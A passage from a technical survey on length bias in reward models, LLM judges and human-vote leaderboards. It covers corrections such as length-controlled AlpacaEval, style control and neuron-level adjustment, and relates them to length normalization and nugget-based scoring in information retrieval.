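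The remaining bias mattered once Li and colleagues trained a language model on the score. With no correction, the model's solutions became 35% shorter. With a full correction curve, refitted on more data, they became 34% longer, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2% before dropping to 16.2%. Training became stable only when they converted the corrected score to pass or fail, so that a solution above the threshold gained nothing from a higher score. This suits tasks with right and wrong answers but would work poorly for best-of-N selection, because many answers would tie.

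A similar correction already exists for LLM judges. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model a judge's score as a multiple of the human score plus terms for features such as length, and subtract only those terms. They argue that removing a feature that both people and the judge value could move the judge further from human opinion. In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), length correlated 0.56 with the judge's scores and 0.38 with the human ones, so much of the judge's apparent bias was agreement with people. Regressing the gap between the two scores on length isolated the excess effect of length on the judge's scores, 0.23 rating points per standard deviation of length.

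### Does a slope fitted on one model hold on another?

A slope of 0.70 worked across several TREC collections because cosine normalization erred in the same direction on all of them. Reward models, however, differ in both the scale of their scores and the direction of their length bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalize length, so a positive slope taken from an older model would make their bias worse.

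Shinoda and colleagues showed how differently two reward models can react. They used FsfairX and a smaller model, GRM-2B, to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, and recorded how often the best answer was longer than the worst.

| Correction | FsfairX | GRM-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 55% |
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 | 41% | 26% |
| Regression | 42% | 53% |

The same penalty left GRM-2B with a strong preference for short answers. Regression adapted to each model, but it also took FsfairX well below 50%, possibly because it fits one curve across prompts.

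A new set of prompts can also change the correction's effect. In RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but in AlpacaEval fewer than 40% do, so a fixed slope changes more decisions there. The curve can shift even for a single scorer. When Li and colleagues lowered the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, they had to refit the offsets and then multiply them by 1.7 before short and long solutions with the same outcome scored alike.

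Refitting a curve is easy when it needs no labels, so there is little reason to reuse an old one. Refitting with labels takes more work, so it makes sense to test an existing correction first. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe such a test for LLM judges in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They use one language model's answers to learn a conversion from judge scores to expected quality, optionally accounting for answer length. For each new language model, they label a small sample of answers and check whether the average prediction error is zero. The conversion held for three other models but failed for one that they had instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 points.

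A length correction's errors need checking separately for short and long answers to the same prompts, because a correction that scores long answers too high and short ones too low can have an average error of zero.

### Correcting inside the model

Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, changes the activations (output values) of some neurons while the model computes the reward, instead of adjusting the finished reward. The researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through each model and recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the answer. They picked out the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with length. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their medians from the 500 examples. It does the same for four other features: paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks, and words repeated from the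 prompt. In all, it changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM-2B and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

The next table gives accuracy on the rest of RewardBench, divided by whether the better answer was the longer or the shorter one.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | None | 89.94% | 89.34% |
| | Fixed penalty | 88.14% | 90.99% |
| | Regression | 90.62% | 88.35% |
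| | CIRM | 90.17% | 89.42% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| | Fixed penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% |
| | Regression | 93.45% | 85.95% |
| | CIRM | 95.25% | 78.02% |

CIRM was the only one of the three corrections to improve all four figures, but the improvements were tiny. It left FsfairX's 17-point gap between the two kinds of pair unchanged. Regression cut that gap to 7.5 points but lost 1.7 points on the pairs where the longer answer was better. CIRM avoids this trade-off on FsfairX mostly because it changes so little.

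Shinoda and colleagues also trained two language models on preferences chosen by each reward model. CIRM raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points over the uncorrected rewards in all four combinations of language model and reward model, and raised the ordinary win rate in three. The gains with FsfairX can't come from a weaker preference for length, because it chose the longer answer 63% of the time with or without CIRM. They may come from the other four features or from chance differences between training runs. On GRM-2B, where CIRM changed far more neurons, the share of longer answers chosen fell from 55% to 52%.

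## Correct an LLM judge's verdicts and win rates

An LLM judge often returns only a choice between two answers, with no score to subtract from, and many companies keep their models' internals private. Researchers can still change the judge's instructions or adjust the win rates they calculate from many verdicts. Either approach should start by finding the direction of the judge's length bias, which varies among judges as much as it did among the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

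### Some judges favour long answers and some don't

You can easily tell from labelled pairs whether a judge favours long or short answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge with 80% accuracy on the first set and 65% on the second has a bias of +15 points, and a negative figure means it favours short answers.

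Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, constructed pairs for this purpose and showed them to five judges. In 50 expansion pairs, a language model wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that elaborated without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call them a tie. Some expansions came out shorter than the originals, so Soumik used actual length to determine which answer was longer. In 25 truncation pairs, a complete answer of about 485 words was paired with the same answer cut to about 182, so the longer answer is better.

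The length score in the table is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Length score, expansion pairs | Accuracy, truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

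If a judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.44 would mean that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time. With 50 pairs, the 95% range around a score can be as wide as ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore clearly favoured longer answers, but Claude's lean towards shorter ones may be chance. Claude's perfect result on the truncation pairs shows that it didn't simply penalize length. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have replaced most of them, so anyone using a current judge has to repeat the measurement.

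### What prompting can do

Soumik also tested several ways of running each judge. One was a prompt to reason step by step before choosing. A combined method added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It also ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. The table shows the changes from a plain prompt. Agreement is measured against human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

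| Judge | Agreement, step by step | Agreement, combined | Length score, step by step | Length score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +1.0 points | +4.5 points | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +7.5 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | +11.5 | +0.18 | +0.26 |

The combined method brought three judges noticeably closer to the human labels, but it shifted four of the five towards longer answers. Claude went from −0.12 to +0.14. The shift may have occurred because the criteria included completeness, and an elaborated answer can look more complete even when it contains no new facts.

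For Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of the gain in agreement probably came from ties. People called 24% of the comparisons a tie. With the plain prompt, these two judges each did so in only 4%, but with the combined method Llama did so in 20% and Gemini in 16%. A tie is wrong when one answer is clearly better. LLMBar consists of such pairs, and the worse answer in each is superficially appealing. On this benchmark, the combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

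None of these prompts told the judge to ignore length. Soumik recommends either standardizing the formatting of answers or telling judges to ignore formatting, but did not test such an instruction. Testing an instruction to ignore length would require both expansion and truncation pairs. A successful instruction would bring the expansion score close to zero and keep truncation accuracy near 100%. If truncation accuracy also fell, the judge would have started to overlook missing content. Fifty pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement, but 400 would narrow the 95% range to about ±0.10.

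### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction adjusts the judge's win rates without changing the judge. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with an answer from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The benchmark's developers originally left length uncontrolled because people showed a similar preference in their data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could gain places by writing more. In response, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

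P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ )

- θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect.
- γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ how much that matters for this model.

Dividing by s puts length differences on a common scale, whatever the units. The tanh function then keeps the result between −1 and 1, because each additional paragraph should matter less than the one before. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and three as 0.995. The function is also symmetrical around zero, so swapping the two models only changes the sign of the length term. Their win rates therefore still add up to 100%, and the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

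Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction difficulties once, from all the models, and then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting win probabilities over all instructions.

Here is an example with invented figures and just two instructions. Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1.2 and s is 1,000 characters.

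| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General advantage, θ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Instruction term, ψ × γ | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Extra length, d | 1,000 characters | 500 characters |
| Length term | 1.2 × tanh(1) = 0.91 | 1.2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.55 |
| Win probability | σ(0.71) = 67% | σ(−0.25) = 44% |
| Win probability at equal length | σ(−0.2) = 45% | σ(−0.8) = 31% |

The win rate falls from 55.5% to 38%, so this model would have been ahead of the baseline only because it wrote more.

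### Results

Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer with as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible, and compared the win rates.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
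| Mixtral 8x7B | Uncorrected | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

Before the correction, a wordy Claude 2.1 scored higher than a concise GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. After the correction, Claude 2.1 was more than 11 points behind. GPT-4 Turbo still lost 8 points when it answered concisely, either because the correction didn't remove all of the bias or because the concise answers left out something useful.

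On the leaderboard, the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The win rate of a version of Mistral tuned with a reward model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Over 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

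The Arena rankings had no length control at that time. Removing the length effect brought the judge closer to ordinary human votes, which suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did. It doesn't show that people had no preference for length, or that their votes measured quality well. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

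Dubois and colleagues also tried dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference, which is much closer to how search engines normalize for length. Division makes sense because a win rate, unlike a reward, has a true zero. The method reached a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena, but it was somewhat easier to influence with the detail prompts. It also lost the guarantee that two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

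### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit this kind of regression by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the short answers lose and the intact ones win. The regression attributes the losses to length, so it predicts that the model would usually win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

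When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's general weakness and only the remainder to length. This cut the corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated.

Truncation lowered GPT-4's score even without the penalty, since every intact version of GPT-4 in the published results had a corrected win rate above 30% with ordinary prompts. But the experiment shows that φ can absorb any weakness that coincides with short answers. A model that gives up on hard questions and replies in one line would create the same pattern without anyone intending it.

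### Pivot and slope without quality labels

The method resembles the pivoted normalization that Amit Singhal and colleagues designed for search engines. The baseline's length acts as the pivot, because the correction changes nothing when the two answers are equally long, and the coefficient φ acts as the slope. If a judge penalizes long answers, φ comes out negative and the correction raises the scores of models that write them, so nobody has to choose the correction's direction in advance.

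The choice of comparison length can affect the ranking, unlike the choice of pivot in a search engine, because each model has its own φ. For example, without the instruction term, a model with θ = 0 and φ = 0.2 wins 50% of comparisons at the baseline's length, and one with θ = −0.2 and φ = 1 wins 45%. If both wrote answers one standard deviation longer, they would win 54% and 64%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length is a simplifying assumption.

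The more important difference is that Singhal and colleagues chose their slope using relevance judgments, whereas φ is fitted only to the judge's own preferences. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute, and wins those, φ will include preference that the longer answers earned through their content. Regression on reward scores has the same weakness when it uses no labels.

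As with reward scores, the remedy is to fit the regression to human votes on the same pairs as well, and remove only the difference between the two length coefficients. If people's coefficient in the worked example were 0.5, compared with the judge's 1.2, keeping a length coefficient of 0.5 would give win probabilities of 55% and 36%. The corrected win rate would then be about 45% instead of 38%. The two coefficients are comparable only if the judge and the people are about equally consistent, because random choices shrink every coefficient in the regression.

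### Why a corrected win rate doesn't correct a verdict

A corrected win rate describes a model's average performance. The probabilities behind it depend on which model wrote the answer and how hard the instruction was, but not on the answer's content. In the example, the corrected probability for the first instruction is 45% whether the long answer was correct or nonsense. These probabilities therefore can't be used to decide which of two particular answers is better, as best-of-N selection and preference training require.

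If the judge gives a probability p, you can subtract the length term from its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With the length term of 0.91 from the first instruction, a 90% probability for the longer answer drops to 78%, and the verdict doesn't change. A 60% probability drops to 38%, and the verdict flips. The subtraction is the same whether the extra words are padding or a necessary part of the answer, so it will reverse some correct verdicts. This method doesn't work if the judge replies only "A" or "B", because there is no probability to adjust.

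Conversely, a leaderboard can be sound even when the verdicts behind it are biased. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as equal, every judge favoured the longer one. The ranking of the models being judged hardly changed, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular model. The bias would still affect a developer who relies on a judge to choose between two close answers.

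Close pairs remain a problem after length is controlled. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, holding all the summaries to a fixed length budget cut the longer one's share of wins from 74% to 57%. But when the judges had to pick a winner, changing the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. For single verdicts, allowing ties is sensible when the answers are close in quality, though Soumik's results on LLMBar show how much harm it can do when they aren't.

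### Style control on leaderboards of human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and ranks models by the votes. In 2024 it added a similar correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a strength for each model. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference + terms for formatting )

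Here, γ is the length coefficient, which is the same for every model. The length difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), which LMSYS then normalizes. Before normalization, the difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalized difference has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of votes against an equally strong rival. The next table shows how some models' ranks changed.

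| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients were small. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

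A style-controlled ranking means something different from a length-controlled AlpacaEval score, because the voters are the people whose preferences the leaderboard is supposed to measure. Some may have good reasons to want longer answers. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The controlled ranking is best read alongside the ordinary one, as an estimate of how the models would compare if they wrote in a similar style.

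LLM judges may need different controls from human voters. Four of the five judges Soumik tested preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, choosing it in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs, while two human annotators chose it in 57%. For Claude and both Gemini models, this preference was much stronger than any length bias, so controlling only for length on a leaderboard that uses one of them would leave the larger bias uncorrected.

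### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval. Shinoda and colleagues reported its scores in 2026 for the models they trained with corrected rewards. Style control has also spread beyond Arena to other leaderboards of human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one that controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the answer it was compared with won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

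Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggested that users associated the wait with more careful thought. Long answers usually take longer to finish loading, so the regression may not separate the effects of length and waiting time very reliably.

Arena has extended the method to other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the ranking formula, one for a tendency to favour the answer on the left and one for models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Arena still maintains style-controlled text rankings, and it updated the published data after andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing.

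In August 2025, however, Arena made the Bradley-Terry ranking without style control the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A length coefficient fitted to chat votes may therefore be wrong for another kind of task, even when people judge both.

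## Choose what to count as length: padding or coverage

The answer-length corrections described so far count words, characters or tokens, and none of these counts distinguishes verbosity from scope. Search researchers tried other units, partly for that reason.

### Count distinct terms

Pivoted cosine normalization still retrieved documents above 20,000 bytes far too often. Amit Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the cosine factor grows. They gave each term a weight of 1 + log(tf), where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, so a term that occurs once has a weight of 1. If every term in a document occurs once, the cosine factor is the square root of the number of distinct terms. Real documents repeat some terms, so the factor grew faster in the TREC documents, roughly as the number of distinct terms to the power 0.6.

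The chance of an accidental match grows faster than the cosine factor. If a query word is equally likely to be any word in the vocabulary, a document with ten times as many distinct terms is ten times as likely to contain it, but its cosine factor is only about four times as large (10^0.6 ≈ 4). Pivoting widens the gap by lowering the factor for long documents further.

Singhal and colleagues therefore put the number of distinct terms itself into the pivoted formula, in place of the cosine factor. The pivot was the average number of distinct terms in a document, 107.89. Because this count ignores repetition, they handled repetition separately, in the term weight:

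(1 + log tf) / (1 + log average tf)

They used average tf, the measure of repetition that Lipani and colleagues later built into BM25, as a sign of verbosity. It works better than the older practice of dividing by the document's largest term count. Suppose a query word occurs five times in each of two documents, while the remaining words each occur once in the first document and five times in the second. The first is more clearly about the query word, but the largest count is five in both, so the older method can't distinguish them.

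They also tried a document's size in bytes. The table shows the best result for each measure on queries 151–200.

| Length measure | Best slope | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, without a pivot | – | 0.2840 |
| Pivoted cosine | 0.75 | 0.3171 |
| Pivoted byte size | 0.30 | 0.3277 |
| Pivoted distinct terms | 0.25 | 0.3361 |

Measuring length by distinct terms beat the best pivoted cosine normalization by 6%, though some of that gain may come from the new term weight. The best slope also depends on the unit of length, so a slope tuned for one unit can't be reused for another.

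Byte size did slightly worse than distinct terms but suits scanned documents. Scanning errors turn one word into several spellings, which inflates the number of distinct terms but hardly changes the number of bytes.

### Two-stage normalization

Na (2014), in *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval*, turned this idea into a method that works with any scoring formula. It starts from a simple equation:

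length = verbosity × scope

Once a measure of scope is chosen, verbosity follows by division. The first stage divides every term count by the document's verbosity. The second stage applies an ordinary scoring formula to the adjusted counts, with scope in place of length. For BM25, leaving out the idf, the weight becomes

adjusted tf / ( k1 × ((1 − b) + b × scope / average scope) + adjusted tf )

If scope is the number of distinct terms, a 300-word document with 100 distinct terms has a verbosity of 3, and a word that appears six times in it counts as two occurrences.

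Na tested three measures of scope: the number of distinct terms, the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, and entropy power. Entropy power is

exp( −Σ p × log p )

where p is each term's share of the words in the document. It equals the number of distinct terms if the document uses them all equally often, and is lower if a few terms dominate. A ten-word text that uses one word nine times and another once has two distinct terms but an entropy power of only 1.4.

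The table shows how much two-stage normalization with entropy power raised mean average precision. The language-model formula ranks documents by how likely their word frequencies are to produce the query. Na set the parameters on queries that were not used for testing.

| Collection | Language model, keyword queries | Language model, sentence queries | BM25, keyword queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUST (mostly news) | +1.4% | +8.0% | +1.4% |
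| WT10G (web) | +8.0% | +15.0% | +6.4% |
| GOV2 (government web pages) | +6.6% | +15.1% | +2.9% |

The gains were larger on web pages, which vary more in verbosity than news articles. Na attributes BM25's smaller gains to its ceiling on term frequency, which already limits the effect of repetition. Two-stage normalization also made BM25 easier to tune. For keyword queries, the best b ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 across the three collections with ordinary BM25, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 with the two-stage version.

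An author can game the method by adding unrelated words. In the earlier 300-word document, with k1 at 1.2, b at 0.3 and an average scope of 100, the word that occurs six times has a weight of 2 / (1.2 + 2), or 0.63. Adding 100 new words at random gives 400 words and 200 distinct terms, so verbosity falls to 2, the adjusted count rises to 3, and the weight rises to 3 / (1.56 + 3), or 0.66. Na regards this leniency towards broad documents as a merit, and for honest authors it often is, but a random list of words can raise the count of distinct terms just as a new topic does.

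### Join a document to a copy of itself

One test for padding needs no relevance judgments. In *A Pólya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval*, Cummins, Paik and Lv (2015) argue that a document joined to copies of itself should keep its score for every query, because copying is no reason to rank a relevant document lower or an irrelevant one higher.

Repeating a document's full text leaves its BM25 score unchanged only when b is 1. Suppose a query word occurs once in a document of average length, with k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.7. Its weight is 0.45. If a copy of the text is appended, the word occurs twice and the length factor rises from 1 to 1.7, so the weight becomes 2 / (1.2 × 1.7 + 2), or 0.50. Further copies push it towards 0.54, a total gain of nearly 20%. Cummins (2016) warns in *A Study of Retrieval Models for Long Documents and Queries* that authors could use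 this trick to promote their pages. Two-stage normalization leaves the score unchanged if scope is the number of distinct terms or entropy power, because copying changes neither, but not if scope is a power of length.

Cummins also simulated a collection with uneven padding. He divided about 528,000 news documents into equal groups, left the first group unchanged, doubled every document in the second, tripled every document in the third, and so on. Average precision changed sharply for a widely used language-model formula, less for BM25, and not at all for the two formulas that pass the test.

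Passing isn't enough to make a formula good for search. One of those two formulas was the weakest language model in Cummins's ordinary retrieval tests, because it doesn't adjust for scope. The other, which Cummins and colleagues had designed, adjusts for scope using the number of distinct terms. On six sets of short queries, it raised average precision by 2% to 4% over the standard language model.

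### What a judge rewards in a long answer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried something close to the copying test on an LLM judge. They repeated each of GPT-4's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts three times and had GPT-4 compare the result with the original. The repeated answers won less than half the time. The test should require only that copying doesn't help, not that the two versions tie, because a reader has to look through the copies to find out that they add nothing.

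Hu and colleagues propose that a judge's view of quality has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the prompt doesn't already determine. Information mass tends to grow with length.

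To test desirability, they prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of loosely related detail, while keeping the entropy close to that of ordinary answers. All five kinds lost clearly to ordinary answers. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers without any instruction that would lower desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

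Entropy doesn't measure usefulness, because an irrelevant fact raises it too. When GPT-4 wrote answers of set lengths, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 71% at an average of 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, although the entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if desirability can explain any result that information mass doesn't.

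AdapAlpaca compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each prompt, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same band. Twenty-five people who work with language models judged both the ordinary and the length-matched pairs. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers under three prompts, the third of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

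| Prompt | Judge, ordinary pairs | People, ordinary pairs | Judge, matched pairs | People, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

People rejected the concise answers even more often than the judge did, so they shared much of the judge's preference for fuller answers. When the answers were matched for length, the judge came within about one point of the human votes.

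Hu and colleagues also criticize length-controlled AlpacaEval, the regression that estimates win rates at equal length. It put the concise answers' win rate at 35.2%, more than 24 points above the human figure for ordinary pairs. But the answers in those pairs differed in length, so the human votes don't measure what the regression estimates. Human votes on length-matched pairs are a fairer standard. Compared with those, the regression was off by 6, 2 and 10 points for the three prompts, which was still less accurate than matching.

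Matching can also show how much of a model's improvement comes from writing longer answers. Training the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO lengthened its average answer from 184 words to 267. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 points against the matched ones, so most of the gain remained after matching.

AdapAlpaca requires 4,025 reference answers, but they only have to be written once. Its length bands are wide, so a 210-word answer may be compared with a 390-word reference. A developer could also target a band where the references are weak. GPT-4's answers of 800 to 1,000 words were worse than its answers of 600 to 800 words, so an 810-word answer may be compared with a weaker reference than a 790-word answer would be.

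### Train a reward model on content and length separately

Hu and colleagues also scored GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. This doesn't show whether the models rewarded padding or coverage, because detailed answers may contain more of both.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) builds training pairs that separate padding from coverage. It starts with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and uses GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants of the answers. Half the variants keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding filler or removing redundant sentences. The other half keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information.

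Kim and colleagues first used the variants to find preferences that depended on length. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If it scores B higher after A is cut to B's length without changing A's meaning, length probably decided the original choice. They flagged a pair when more than half of such substitutions reversed the preference, which happened in 47% of pairs. They had left out pairs in which the shorter answer won, so 47% isn't the rate for preference data in general.

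They then trained reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer an original answer to an equally long version with worse content. The first comparison relies on the shortened A keeping everything of value. They used a classifier to check that it kept the meaning, but if the classifier missed the loss of a useful detail, the training would penalize A for an omission that wasn't in the original.

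On pairs from Chatbot Arena where people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, retraining raised the model's accuracy from 25% to 49%, about the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 51%, and its accuracy on the ordinary chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. These tests show that the training removed a preference for length, but not that the model had learned to recognize better content.

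Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. A language model trained with the new reward won 33% of comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, up from 28% with the old reward, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the higher win rate, because ODIN, another method for reducing length bias, produced slightly shorter answers that won only 11%.

### Count facts and allow some length for each

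The TREC question-answering track graded free-text answers against a list of facts. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the procedure from 2003. An assessor lists "information nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, and marks as vital the ones a good answer must include. The rest are acceptable but optional, and later work calls them "okay" nuggets.

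The track's score combined coverage with a length allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each fact found:

recall = vital facts found / all vital facts

allowance = 100 × (vital facts found + okay facts found)

precision = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, otherwise allowance / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The constant β sets how much recall matters compared with precision. TREC set it to 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004. Facts labeled "okay" don't raise recall, but they do increase how long an answer can be before its precision drops.

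Suppose a question has four vital facts and three okay ones. A concise answer gives three vital facts and one okay fact in 360 characters. A padded answer gives the same four facts in 1,200 characters. A fuller answer, also 1,200 characters long, gives all seven.

| Answer | Recall | Allowance | Precision | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.75 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
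| Padded | 0.75 | 400 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Fuller | 1.00 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The padded and fuller answers are equally long, but the formula gives them very different scores. Whether the fuller answer outscores the concise one depends on β, so someone still has to choose β by deciding how much to value a reader's time.

Recent TREC tracks apply fact lists to answers that language models write from retrieved documents. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which uses a language model to write the facts, label each one vital or okay, and decide whether an answer supports it fully, partly or not at all. The scores are versions of recall. Recall alone gives the concise and padded answers above the same score, 0.75, so discouraging padding requires a length allowance or a fixed word limit.

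Other designs state each fact as a question and its answer. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that this format allows for questions with several valid answers. TREC's 2024 track on reports from foreign-language sources used such questions. According to *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), several sentences that answered the same question counted only once, and an answer earned credit only if a cited document supported it. Repeating or inventing facts therefore didn't raise the score. Even the best systems covered less than half of the listed facts.

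### Costs, and ways to game each measure

Fact lists are expensive to write by hand. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark of technical questions, used GPT-4o to extract the facts from existing Stack Overflow answers. Checking answers also costs money, and the number of facts varies widely. One biomedical question set in *KARL* (2026), which uses fact lists to evaluate search agents, averages about seven facts per question. *RAVine* (2025) set its limit at 60 facts per query, enough to hold all the vital facts for about 95% of queries, because it found that lower limits made the evaluation less accurate. A short list is especially unfair to thorough answers under the TREC formula, because a correct fact missing from the list adds nothing to the length allowance and so counts as padding.

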